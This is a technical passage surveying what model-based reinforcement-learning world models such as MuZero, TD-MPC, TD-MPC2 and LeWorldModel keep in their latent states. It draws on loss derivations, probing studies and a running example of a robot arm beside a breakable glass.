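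| All policies | The value function, which ignores the glass | 4 | Everything about the glass |
| Always wait | A function that scores the glass | 2 | What sweeping does |
| Always wait, always sweep | A function that scores the glass | 0 | Nothing |

In the middle row, the reward depends on the glass, but the model can still be wrong about the action that breaks it. The on-policy bisimulation metric has the same gap.

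The definition requires someone to choose the functions, and choosing all of them brings back the perfect model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed that choice. A model is properly value equivalent for Π if every policy in Π has the same value function in the model as in the real environment:

$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

This set usually contains many models even when Π includes every policy. Suppose the state has two parts, x and y, and values depend only on x. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of properly equivalent models is then strictly larger than the set of models that match the updates of all functions. They note that a model can assign any dynamics to y without harming planning, and give the background of an image as an example of y. Values do not depend on the glass either, so the theory does not distinguish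 it from a background.

They also prove that if a model is properly equivalent for all deterministic policies, its optimal policy is also optimal in the real environment. A robot planning with such a model would therefore lose no reward, even if glasses never broke in the model. They also sampled a properly equivalent model of a version of Four Rooms, a small grid maze, and traced paths through it. The paths included diagonal moves that the maze forbids, but every policy still had the right value because the errors balanced out. A value-equivalent model can therefore have false physics as well as missing objects.

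A value-aware loss doesn't require the model to leave out the glass. A model that tracks the glass perfectly has zero loss, just like one that ignores it, so the loss doesn't favor either. By contrast, the loss in Deep Bisimulation for Control pulls the latent states of intact and broken scenes together. With a value-aware loss, whether the model keeps the glass depends on other things, such as the network's size, its starting weights and any additional losses.

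A model's size probably has a large effect on what it leaves out. Grimm and colleagues (2020) collected data with random actions in Four Rooms, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task, then limited the capacity of the transition model. Policies learned from value-equivalent models got more reward than those learned from maximum-likelihood models, especially when capacity was tightly limited. Leaving out the glass helps a small model because it frees capacity for the block. A large model doesn't need to free that capacity, so we would have to inspect it to find out what it kept.

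### MuZero's loss

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). It matched DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

MuZero has an encoder, a dynamics model that predicts the next latent state and the reward, and a prediction network that outputs a policy and a value for each latent state. To choose a move, it runs a tree search in which the dynamics model takes the place of the game's rules. For training, it takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the observations up to its starting point, and rolls the dynamics model forward for K steps using the actions actually taken. In the experiments K was 5. The loss adds up the errors at each step:

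$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r_t^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p_t^k)\Big]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The loss compares the reward prediction r with the observed reward u. It compares the value prediction v with a target z, which is the final result in board games and, in Atari, the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The target for the policy prediction p is π, the proportion of the search's visits that went to each move. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

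No term in MuZero's loss compares the latent state with an image, or a predicted latent state with an encoded one. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that there is "no direct constraint" on the latent state to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation. They present this as an advantage, since the model has much less information to maintain and predict. If the glass never affects the reward, almost nothing in the loss trains the network to encode it. The policy term is a possible exception, because if the search happened to favour different moves when a glass was present, the network would need to represent the glass to predict those moves.

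In 2021, Grimm and colleagues showed that, under a smoothness assumption, a simplified form of MuZero's loss, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the squared loss for proper value equivalence. The bound covers only the policy that collected the data, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires equivalence for all deterministic policies. Adding a loss for stored past policies improved MuZero's median Atari score by a small but significant amount.

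In *Toward Understanding State Representation Learning in MuZero*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. They proved that a learner that trains its latent model by predicting costs alone can find a near-optimal representation and controller from a finite amount of data. Near-optimality is measured by the cost, so the result does not guarantee that the representation keeps information about an object that the cost leaves out.

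### Evidence from trained MuZero agents

MuZero doesn't always learn a value-equivalent model, even for things that affect reward. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From sampled states, they tried every action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two, and compared the true discounted reward with the model's prediction. The error tended to be larger for sequences that MuZero's own policy was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave poor estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

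He and colleagues then let the search explore without guidance from the learned policy. With the learned model, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In normal play the policy steers the search towards actions that the model predicts well, which hides much of the model's error. In the table example, this suggests that a robot whose policy never sweeps could badly misjudge a sweep even when the shards would jam the block. But the experiment measured errors in predicted reward, so it can't show whether the encoder lost information or the dynamics model used it badly. He and colleagues also warn against extending their results to systems with additional losses.

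*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) gives more favourable evidence from the latent states themselves. It describes MuZero trained on MountainCar, the hill-climbing task on which plain bisimulation learning had failed. The true state consists of position and velocity, while the latent state had four dimensions. In three-dimensional projections, the latent states were crowded into one small region before training. After training, they formed a bent and stretched but recognisable copy of the true state space, although MuZero's training targets never included position or velocity.

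In MountainCar, the car's position and velocity both determine how soon it reaches the top, so any model that predicts value well needs them. The task has no reward-irrelevant objects, so its latent states can show that reward is enough for a model to recover what reward depends on, but not whether the model keeps anything else.

De Vries and colleagues also traced a single successful run through the latent space in two ways, first by encoding every observation, then by encoding only the first and letting the dynamics model predict the later latent states. The two paths went through quite different regions, and the same thing happened repeatedly in other experiments. This complicates any test for lost objects, because a probe trained on encoded latent states could fail on predicted ones that still contain the information but store it in a different form.

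### Decoding the latent states in five games

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed observations from MuZero's latent states in Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. On positions from late in training, the decoder drew the stones in the board games accurately. In the Atari games it got most outlines right but left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The Atari pictures got worse with each step the dynamics model rolled forward, particularly for small moving objects.

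The ball is probably missing from the decoded picture because the decoder failed to draw it, even though the latent state held its position. The agent still averaged about 359 points, which would be hard to do without information about the ball. The ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to a loss that averages over the whole picture. Its absence is not an example of value-aware forgetting, because the ball decides whether a Breakout player scores and is therefore highly relevant to reward.

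The larger problem is that Guei and colleagues trained the decoder jointly with MuZero, so the reconstruction loss shaped the latent states along with reward, value and policy prediction. In the Atari games, a further loss pulled predicted latent states towards encoded ones. The decoder may be able to draw an object only because the reconstruction loss led the latent states to include it.

To check whether the decoder affected play, the researchers trained a second model for each game with the decoder loss set to zero. The board-game scores below are Elo ratings, with the decoder-free model fixed at 1,000. The rest are average game scores.

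| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder made no significant difference to play overall. On Breakout, they also varied the weight of the decoder loss from 1 to 35, with and without the loss that aligns latent states. Scores ranged from 331 to 384 with no clear trend, but the decoded pictures were mostly wrong at weights up to 15 and much better from 25 upwards. Some of that improvement may come from better-trained decoders rather than richer latent states. Still, scores were similar even when the pictures were very different, so a good score is poor evidence about what a latent state contains.

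It would be cleaner to train MuZero on its original loss, freeze it, and then train a decoder or probe on its latent states to detect an object that never affects the score.

### How a value-aware loss can drop a rare hazard

These losses can fail to preserve even information that affects reward. A loss is calibrated if minimising it leads to a correct model. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the iterated value-aware loss and MuZero's loss, as normally used, are not calibrated when the dynamics model is stochastic, meaning that it samples the next state from the probabilities it predicts.

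The trouble comes from sampling. In practice the learner often draws a next state ŝ from the model, and compares its value with the value of the next state that actually occurred. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is then

$$\Big(\mathbb E[V(\hat s)]-\mathbb E[V(s')]\Big)^2+\text{Var}\big(V(\hat s)\big)$$

The first term is the error that training is meant to remove. The second penalises the model for being uncertain, even when the world is uncertain.

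Return to the glass that has just shattered, with its one in ten chance of a jam, and let the arm wait. The next state's value is −2.00 if the pieces jam the block and −0.29 if they don't. Let a model give the jam a probability q. Its loss is

$$1.71^2\times\big[(q-0.1)^2+q(1-q)\big]=1.71^2\times(0.01+0.8q)$$

The loss is lowest at q = 0, where the model predicts that the jam never happens. The correct model, with q = 0.1, has a loss nine times as large. Training on this loss therefore pushes the model to leave out the jam, even though the jam reduces reward, unlike the harmless broken glass.

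Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. This leaves only the squared error, which is lowest at the correct q. The correction isn't enough when the same loss also trains the value function, as in MuZero. Even if the dynamics model is perfect, that loss pulls together the values of different states that could have followed the same starting point, such as a jammed block and a free one. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function separately.

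Most systems of this type, including MuZero and TD-MPC2, avoid the variance penalty because their deterministic dynamics models predict a single next latent state. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, such a model can match the expected next value even in a random environment. For the shattered glass, it could predict a latent state with a value of −0.46, the average of the two outcomes. The value is correct, but the latent state needn't correspond to either a jammed or a free block, and probing it for the shards might give no meaningful result.

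In tests on 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. On simulated humanoid robots, the correction clearly improved agents trained with a MuZero-style loss, but it helped less on simulated dogs. On the humanoid tasks, training on the iterated value-prediction loss alone was stable, but the agents achieved only trivial performance until the researchers added a loss for predicting the next latent state.

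## What does the TD-MPC loss require the latent state to keep?

Adding a loss for predicting the next latent state enabled the simulated humanoids to learn, whereas they had learned almost nothing from value prediction alone. TD-MPC has included such a loss from the start. Unlike MuZero, it therefore penalises a model that represents the glass but mispredicts it. However, it does not penalise an encoder that leaves the glass out.

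### Five networks and three losses

*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC for robots whose actions are lists of motor commands. The method combines temporal-difference learning, a way of training value estimates, with model predictive control, the repeated short-range planning that TD-MPC2 also uses.

TD-MPC has the same five networks as TD-MPC2: the encoder h, the dynamics model d, the reward predictor R, the value predictor Q and the policy π, which proposes actions.

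For training, the learner takes a short stretch of recorded experience and encodes only the first observation. The dynamics model predicts the later latent states from the recorded actions. At each step i the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L_i=\;&c_1\big(R(z_i,a_i)-r_i\big)^2\\&+c_2\big(Q(z_i,a_i)-[\,r_i+\gamma Q^-(z_{i+1},\pi(z_{i+1}))\,]\big)^2\\&+c_3\,\lVert d(z_i,a_i)-h^-(s_{i+1})\rVert^2\end{aligned}$$

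The first term compares the predicted reward with the recorded one. The second compares the predicted value with the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next latent state. The third, which Hansen and colleagues call latent state consistency, compares the predicted next latent state with the encoding of the real next observation. A minus sign marks a copy of a network whose weights slowly follow the original's, and training treats the copy's outputs as fixed.

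The default weights are 0.5 for reward, 0.1 for value and 2 for consistency. The learner sums the losses over a five-step rollout and halves the weight at each step, so an error at the fifth step counts one sixteenth as much as an error at the first.

Each predicted latent state depends on the one before it, so an error in a reward predicted several steps ahead can change the encoder. Suppose the first image shows shards in the block's path, and the block reaches them three steps later. If the encoded latent state leaves out the shards, the model predicts too high a reward at that step. Backpropagation carries the error back through three applications of the dynamics model to the encoder, and the update pushes the encoder to represent the shards in the first image. The value term does the same for consequences that come after the rollout ends.

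A separate objective trains the policy to choose actions with high Q-values. These updates change only the policy's weights, so they don't affect what the encoder represents.

### The aim of leaving things out

Hansen and colleagues argue that modeling everything in an environment, including irrelevant details such as shading, is very inefficient. They want the model to learn only what predicts reward, which they call a far easier problem. They present the consistency term as a replacement for predicting future images, since it trains the model on what comes next without requiring it to predict shading. By their criterion, the harmlessly broken glass is also an irrelevant detail.

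TD-MPC2 has almost the same aim. Hansen and colleagues describe a "maximally useful" model as one that accurately predicts returns from a sequence of actions. They renamed the consistency loss "joint-embedding prediction", after a family of methods that compare two encodings instead of two images. They also made several changes that could affect what the latent state keeps.

| | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
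|---|---|---|
| Size of the latent state | 50 numbers (100 for humanoids and dogs) | 512 numbers |
| Constraint on the latent state | None | 64 groups of eight numbers, each group summing to 1 |
| Target for the next latent state | Slowly updated copy of the encoder | Current encoder, with its output held fixed |
| Reward and value losses | Squared error | Cross-entropy over 101 bins |
| Weights for consistency, reward and value | 2, 0.5 and 0.1 | 20, 0.1 and 0.1 |
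| Length of the training rollout | 5 steps | 3 steps |
| Learnable weights in the default model | About 1 million | About 5 million |

The loss weights in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because cross-entropy and squared error have different scales. The larger latent state leaves more room for information about the glass. In the largest TD-MPC2 model, with 317 million parameters, the latent state has 1,376 numbers.

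SimNorm constrains the latent state by passing each group of eight numbers through a softmax, so that they are positive and add up to 1. Since the eighth number in each group follows from the other seven, 448 of the 512 can vary independently. TD-MPC places no limit on its latent states, and its gradients sometimes grew until training broke down. Hansen and colleagues found SimNorm essential for stable training. But SimNorm doesn't require the latent state to contain information about the image, because an encoder could output the same 64 groups for every image.

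The TD-MPC2 paper warns that misspecified rewards can lead to unintended outcomes that are hard to anticipate. A reward that covers moving the block but omits the glass is misspecified in this way.

### The glass, term by term

Suppose the glass breaks and its pieces fall clear of the block. As with MuZero's loss, an encoder that drops the glass can still bring the reward and value terms to zero. Only accidental effects push the encoder to represent the glass. For example, if the policy happens to choose worse actions when the glass is broken, its value depends on the glass until training corrects the policy.

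Suppose one encoder outputs only the positions and velocities of the arm and block, and another outputs the same numbers plus one that is 1 when the glass is intact and 0 when it is broken. If both dynamics models are perfect, the consistency loss is zero for both encoders, so it doesn't favour either.

The two encoders lead to different losses when the dynamics model is wrong. Suppose the second model predicts that the glass survives a sweep that breaks it. The squared error is 1, and its weight is 2, so it adds 2 to the loss. A reward prediction would have to be wrong by 2 metres to add as much. The pseudo-code for TD-MPC averages the squared error over the entries of the latent state. With 50 entries, the equivalent reward error falls to about 0.28 metres, which is still large for a small table. So if the encoder represents the glass strongly and the recorded data contain sweeps, the loss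 substantially penalizes a model that hasn't learned how glasses break.

The penalty depends on how far apart the encoder puts the two scenes. If the extra number changes by 0.1 instead of 1 when the glass breaks, the squared error is 100 times smaller. The model may then use its capacity to reduce larger errors and never learn to predict this change.

### Can training make the glass fade?

An encoder could also lower the consistency loss by encoding hard-to-predict facts at a smaller scale. In the extreme, it could collapse to a single latent state, as a bisimulation encoder can when rewards are rare. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this collapse as an apparent defect of methods that learn by predicting their own latent states. In TD-MPC, the reward and value terms prevent complete collapse because a constant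 latent state can't predict where the block is going, but they don't require the encoder to keep information about the glass.

Fixed targets provide some protection, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a sweep breaks the glass half the time, for reasons that the latent state doesn't contain. The encoder outputs g for an intact glass and 0 for a broken one. The copy that supplies the target outputs ḡ and 0. After a sweep, the dynamics model predicts w times g. The average squared error is

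$$\big(wg-\tfrac12\bar g\big)^2+\tfrac14\bar g^2$$

The second part comes from the unpredictable outcome. If training could adjust ḡ, it could remove the whole error by shrinking g and ḡ to zero, which would erase the glass. With ḡ fixed, only the first part depends on g, and that part is zero when w is one half and g equals ḡ, so the unpredictability does not push g toward zero.

Ni and colleagues argue more generally that a fixed target can help a learner meet the prediction condition without collapse. In a real network, the same weights encode many facts and the dynamics model is never quite right, so the signal for the glass could still grow or shrink by chance.

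### How the glass might survive by accident

An untrained encoder already passes on a lot of information. For a simulated walking robot with numerical inputs, TD-MPC's encoder takes 24 numbers, expands them to 256 and outputs 50. Because it has more outputs than inputs, the encoder will usually give different inputs different latent states even with its random initial weights. If one of the 24 inputs recorded whether a glass was intact, the latent state would probably contain that fact before training began, and removing it would not lower the loss. TD-MPC2's encoder has 512 outputs for the same robot, which leaves even more room for such information.

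Image inputs are less favourable for keeping information about the glass. TD-MPC compresses three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers, into 50. The few numbers that describe the glass would still fit, but nothing makes a randomly initialised network extract them. A small glass might change the latent state only slightly. The latent state might keep more information if the glass's edges and colours resembled the block's, because features learned for the block would then respond to the glass too.

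TD-MPC2 trains its encoder at a third of the learning rate of its other networks, which might help preserve some of the encoder's initial features. The effect could be negligible over millions of updates.

### A minimum without a maximum

In their work on latent self-prediction, Ni and colleagues classify TD-MPC's ideal encoder as one whose latent state is enough to predict reward, value and the next latent state. Predicting reward and the next latent state is equivalent to the grouping condition for bisimulation, which an encoder can meet whether or not it keeps information about the harmless glass. Unlike the loss in Deep Bisimulation for Control, TD-MPC's consistency term doesn't set a distance between the latent states of the intact and broken scenes.

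Ni and colleagues also prove that the reward term adds no further requirement once the other two losses are perfect. The model can recover the reward from the optimal values and the next latent state:

$$r=Q(z,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(z',a')$$

The reward equals the value of an action minus the discounted best value one step later, averaged over possible next latent states if the next state is uncertain. With the block 0.20 metres from the target, the value of pushing is −0.29, and the best value one step later is −0.10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward must therefore be −0.29 + 0.9 × 0.10 = −0.20. In practice, a separate reward loss may still make learning easier.

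*Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves what the latent state must keep at minimum. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting encodings, and the paper's version adds a network that predicts a chosen quantity, such as the reward, from the latent state. The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic and that both prediction losses are zero everywhere. When the chosen quantity is the reward, two observations must then have different latent states if their rewards differ now or would differ after some shared sequence of actions.

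The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two observations have the same latent state, but their rewards differ after some sequence of actions. The reward predictor gives them the same reward, and since its loss is zero, their true rewards must be equal. For any action, the dynamics model predicts the same next latent state for both. The consistency loss is also zero, so the real next observations must share that latent state. Repeating the argument shows that their rewards are equal after every sequence of actions, which contradicts the assumption.

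A perfectly trained encoder therefore has to distinguish a clear path from one that the glass shards have jammed. If sweeping the glass would cause a jam, it also has to distinguish a table with the glass from an empty one. The theorem doesn't apply to harmless breakage. Yu and colleagues call their guarantee one-sided because an encoder may separate states that it could have merged.

For limited data, Yu and colleagues prove a weaker version of the guarantee that covers only the differences visible in recorded experience. If the robot has never swept the arm with a glass on the table, a model can map the two tables to the same latent state and still have zero training loss. TD-MPC's value predictor learns about recorded actions, not only those the current policy prefers, so a single recorded sweep creates some training pressure to represent the hazard.

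### A counting test

Yu and colleagues tested their theory with a simplified version of TD-MPC2. Each image contained zero to eight objects, and each action added or removed one. The reward was 1 when there were exactly four. All objects in an episode had the same shape and colour, and their positions changed randomly at every step. The researchers trained the model on 300,000 steps of mostly random behaviour, then used a decoder that could not affect the encoder to check which details remained in the latent state.

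| Signals that trained the encoder | Object count | Shape, colour and position |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and next latent state | Nine separate clusters | Decoder recovered none |
| Reward only | Three coarse groups | Decoder recovered none |
| A random function of the image and next latent state | Separate latent states, not organised by count | Decoder recovered position and part of the shape and colour |

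The first row matches the theorem. Images with six and seven objects both earn zero reward, but removing two objects earns a reward only if there were six, so the latent state has to distinguish them. The encoder trained on reward alone grouped the counts as zero to two, three to five, and six to eight. The encoder trained on the next latent state alone put every image in one cluster.

The loss of shape and colour is more worrying for the glass. Both stayed constant throughout an episode, so predicting them would have been easy, yet the decoder couldn't recover them. The experiment shows that an encoder trained on reward and consistency can drop a stable, visible fact without direct pressure to do so.

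Several choices made this outcome more likely. The researchers used a 69-layer encoder to encourage merging, and reported the moment when the clusters were most compact. The clusters sometimes spread into large blobs, which may have contained more detail. Their model also lets training adjust the target, unlike TD-MPC and TD-MPC2. In the earlier calculation, this removes the protection for unpredictable facts, such as the objects' random positions. The result is good evidence that the loss permits forgetting, but not that TD-MPC2 would forget the same things.

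### Removing, replacing and adding losses

Hansen and colleagues tested the consistency term on 15 control tasks with numerical inputs, using five runs per setting. They compared it with no extra loss, which makes training similar to MuZero's, with a loss for reconstructing the inputs, and with a contrastive loss adapted from image learning. Both alternative losses improved returns over no extra loss, and consistency gave the most reliable returns across tasks. They measured only reward, so we can't tell whether the consistency term kept more information or just organised the relevant information better.

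Hansen and colleagues also trained models on walking and adapted them to running. Learning was almost as fast when they froze the encoder as when they let every network change, but much slower when they froze the dynamics model too. They concluded that the dynamics model is more specific to its task than the encoder. So an encoder that happens to represent the glass could still feed a dynamics model that predicts the glass's future badly. Like DBC's transfer test, this one involved a single body, so it doesn't show that the encoder keeps information about other objects. Hansen and colleagues expected general-purpose models to gain more than TD-MPC from unrelated tasks in the same environment.

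*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyzes simplified linear models with distractions. It explains why latent self-prediction helps when combined with value learning, as in TD-MPC, while reconstruction can provide more useful features on its own. "Useful" here means useful for learning the task, so the result doesn't imply that either loss would keep information about a broken glass that doesn't affect the task.

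*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that, for a different reinforcement-learning method, latent self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. It conjectures that the extra loss helps the value network retain information when the reward is uninformative. If so, the loss might also help retain information about the glass, but the theory only supports retaining what later rewards need, and anything else the network keeps is incidental.

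In *Model Predictive Control with Self-supervised Representation Learning*, Matthies, Hafez and colleagues (2023) added a decoder to TD-MPC and kept the original three losses. A fourth loss compares the real observation with the decoder's reconstruction from the latent state. The planner never uses the decoder. With numerical inputs, the modified agent learned faster and performed better overall on two of three tasks. On the third, it started faster but finished lower. With image inputs, the returns after 500,000 steps (five runs) were mixed.

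| Task | TD-MPC | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 561 ± 35 | 435 ± 79 |
| Reacher Easy | 668 ± 217 | 768 ± 178 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 442 ± 187 | 392 ± 132 |

The drop on Cheetah Run is about 22 percent, while the other two differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Matthies and colleagues tuned the weight of the reconstruction loss separately for each task. They suggest that unnecessary information in the latent state may have made learning less stable on the simpler numerical tasks, but they didn't measure what the latent state contained. A reconstruction loss would penalize an encoder that left out the glass. These returns show that adding one can lower reward, but not how much information the loss preserves.

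### What probes have found

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained nonlinear probes on TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and LeWM in three simple control tasks. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and tested the probes on held-out episodes. Across the three models, the error for positions was between 0 and 7 percent of the shuffled baseline in most conditions. For velocities it was between 3 and 22 percent, and models given numerical inputs did much better than models given image inputs.

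Those probes tested for the physical state of the system the agent controlled, such as the cart's position and the pole's angle. As with MuZero on MountainCar, the reward depends on these quantities, so the results can't show whether the model keeps information about an object that doesn't affect the reward.

*Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) examined whether TD-MPC's latent states remain usable in new surroundings. Mesbah and Wu trained agents in one room of a small grid world, with six random starts per setting, then froze the models and tested them in three other rooms. The agents received numerical inputs rather than images. One version gave the agent its absolute position and direction, another gave its direction and the distances to nearby obstacles, and a third gave both sets.

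The reward was 1 minus the distance to a goal divided by 12, so position mattered throughout training. Mesbah and Wu trained linear probes to read the agent's direction and its position within the room, then applied them in the other rooms. Guessing would give 25 percent accuracy for direction, and always predicting the average would score zero for position. They also measured how similar the latent states were for matching positions in different rooms.

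The probes didn't always transfer. The biggest failures occurred when the agent received absolute coordinates and the researchers moved the whole room by 26 or 39 grid cells without changing its layout. Latent states built from distances were more stable. As with MuZero's predicted latent states, the information may still have been there in a different form. A probe trained with the glass at one end of the table might therefore fail at the other end even if every latent state contained information about the glass.

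Another of their probes comes closer to testing whether the latent state keeps information irrelevant to reward. They trained a classifier to identify which of the four rooms a latent state came from, again with a chance level of 25 percent. The agents had trained in only one room, so their training had never required them to distinguish rooms. But absolute coordinates reveal the room directly, so the classifier could succeed by using input coordinates that had passed through the encoder. Its success would show that unneeded information can survive by accident when the inputs are numerical, but it would be weak evidence that a latent state keeps information about a glass in a camera image.

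No published study appears to have trained a probe on TD-MPC or TD-MPC2, with either numerical or image inputs, to detect a separate object that never affects the reward. If a glass's condition is already one of the numerical inputs, the latent state has a good chance of keeping it, because the latent state is often larger than the input. With images, the encoder first has to extract the glass's condition from thousands of pixels, and neither the reward term nor the consistency term trains it to do so.

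## What is lost when a decoder-free model is trained without reward?

TD-MPC trains its latent state to predict reward, value and the next latent state. Some decoder-free models predict only the next latent state, so their loss doesn't depend on reward. These models can't drop the harmlessly broken glass for being irrelevant to reward, but they may still lose it, because what they keep depends on how predictable a feature is and, in some versions, on whether the agent's actions change it.

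### Two losses and no reward

These models are reward-free versions of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). With LeWM, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, reduced the recipe to two losses. The encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, and a predictor takes recent latent states and actions and outputs the next latent state. The training data are recorded images and actions, with no rewards and no description of a task. The loss is

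$$\mathcal L=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the real next image. TD-MPC holds that encoding fixed, but LeWM lets training adjust it, so the encoder could bring the first term to zero by giving every image the same latent state.

SIGReg, the second term, prevents this collapse. It projects a batch Z of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction depart from a standard bell curve. If the values match along every direction, the latent states follow a 192-dimensional bell curve, which is impossible if they are all the same. The weight λ is 0.1.

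SIGReg forces the latent states to spread out, but any feature of the scene can supply the spread. Suppose the latent state is a single number. One feature of the scene, p, differs between episodes but stays constant within each, like the colour of a tablecloth. Another, u, takes a fresh random value at every step. Both follow a standard bell curve, and the encoder can mix them in any proportion:

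$$z=\cos\theta\cdot p+\sin\theta\cdot u$$

For every θ, z also follows a standard normal distribution, so SIGReg's penalty is the same for all of them. The best prediction of the next z is cos θ · p, which leaves an average squared error of sin²θ. The loss is therefore lowest at θ = 0, where z contains no information about u. This would hold even if u alone determined the reward. A longer latent state can hold both features, but every number that encodes u adds to the prediction error, while numbers that encode other predictable details, such as the tablecloth's pattern, do not.

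A standing glass resembles p if its place on the table varies between recordings. The predictor also receives the action, so it may be able to predict that a sweep will break the glass. The loss therefore somewhat encourages the encoder to represent the glass, unlike reward and value prediction. The scatter of the shards is closer to u. If every recording shows the same intact glass in the same place, the glass adds no variation, and representing it doesn't lower the loss.

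### What LeWorldModel keeps

Maes and colleagues trained probes on LeWM's frozen latent states in several simulated tasks, including Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block around a plane, and OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm picks up a cube. The table gives the correlation between the probe's prediction and the true value, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Quantity | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
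|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Agent's position | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Push-T | Block's position | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Push-T | Block's angle | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| OGBench-Cube | Position of the arm's tip | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| OGBench-Cube | Rotation of the arm's tip | 0.124 | 0.213 |

A reward-free model can keep an object's position very accurately without any signal that the object matters. But the losses can also be severe, as with the rotation of the arm's tip. The images did contain this rotation, because a nonlinear probe for it reached a score of 0.917 on DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen image network trained on about 124 million pictures. A decoder trained afterwards on LeWM's latent states, without affecting them, reproduced the layout of the scene and the cube's movement but lost the angle of the arm's tip.

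Maes and colleagues also measured how much prediction error rose after impossible events. Suddenly moving an object to a random place raised the error significantly in all three environments they tested. Abruptly changing an object's colour raised it less, and not significantly. By analogy, the error might rise more when a glass disappears than when it cracks in place.

The probe results cover only the agent's body and the object it manipulates, not uninvolved objects like the glass.

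### One feature at a time

Pendharkar's study is the clearest test of what determines whether an encoder keeps information. In it, an encoder lost a plainly visible bit. Each image had a striped background, which changed by a fixed rule and so was fully predictable, and a small patch that showed the bit. In some versions the agent's action toggled the bit, and in others the bit changed by chance. The study also varied whether the bit affected the reward. When it did, the reward was 1 if the action matched the bit.

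Pendharkar trained the same encoder architecture under six objectives, and then a linear probe tried to read the bit. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Training objective | Controllable, sets reward | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, sets reward | Uncontrollable, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predict next latent state | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
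| Same, with the action as input | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Same, with a loss for controllable features | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informative actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Predict next latent state and reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The glass corresponds to the second column of results. Adding reward to latent prediction restored the bit only where it determined the reward, so a feature like the glass stayed at chance. Reconstruction kept the bit in all four versions, including the two where it was useless for the task.

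Estimates of mutual information, which measures how much knowing the latent state reduces uncertainty about the bit, agreed with the probes. For one bit, mutual information can't exceed 0.693 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). For the uncontrollable bit that set the reward, the estimate was 0.00 nats under every reward-free predictive objective and 0.69 nats with reward. The latent states of the encoders that lost the bit still varied along roughly 40 effective dimensions, so these encoders had not collapsed.

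Two of the 1.00 scores for inverse dynamics (inferring the action from successive latent states) need qualification. The scores in the table come from a policy that usually chose the action matching the bit, so the action itself revealed the bit. With random actions, accuracy on the uncontrollable bit that set the reward fell to 0.52. The controllable bit probably remained in the latent state because toggling it was the action's only visible effect. This wouldn't protect information about the glass, because actions also move the arm. The loss for controllable features is also less reliable than its average of 0.67 suggests, since one of three random starts reached 1.00 and the other two stayed near chance.

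The row with the action as input is the most surprising, because the encoder still lost the controllable bit even though a predictor that knows the action can in principle predict exactly when the bit will toggle. Unpredictability therefore can't be the whole explanation. In a second environment, Pendharkar changed only how often an uncontrollable bit repeated its last value. Plain latent prediction kept the bit perfectly when it never changed, but accuracy fell to 0.61 when it was random. These results suggest that the encoder is most likely to keep a feature that stays the same, and that it can lose a feature that is predictable in principle if the background contains plenty that is easier to predict.

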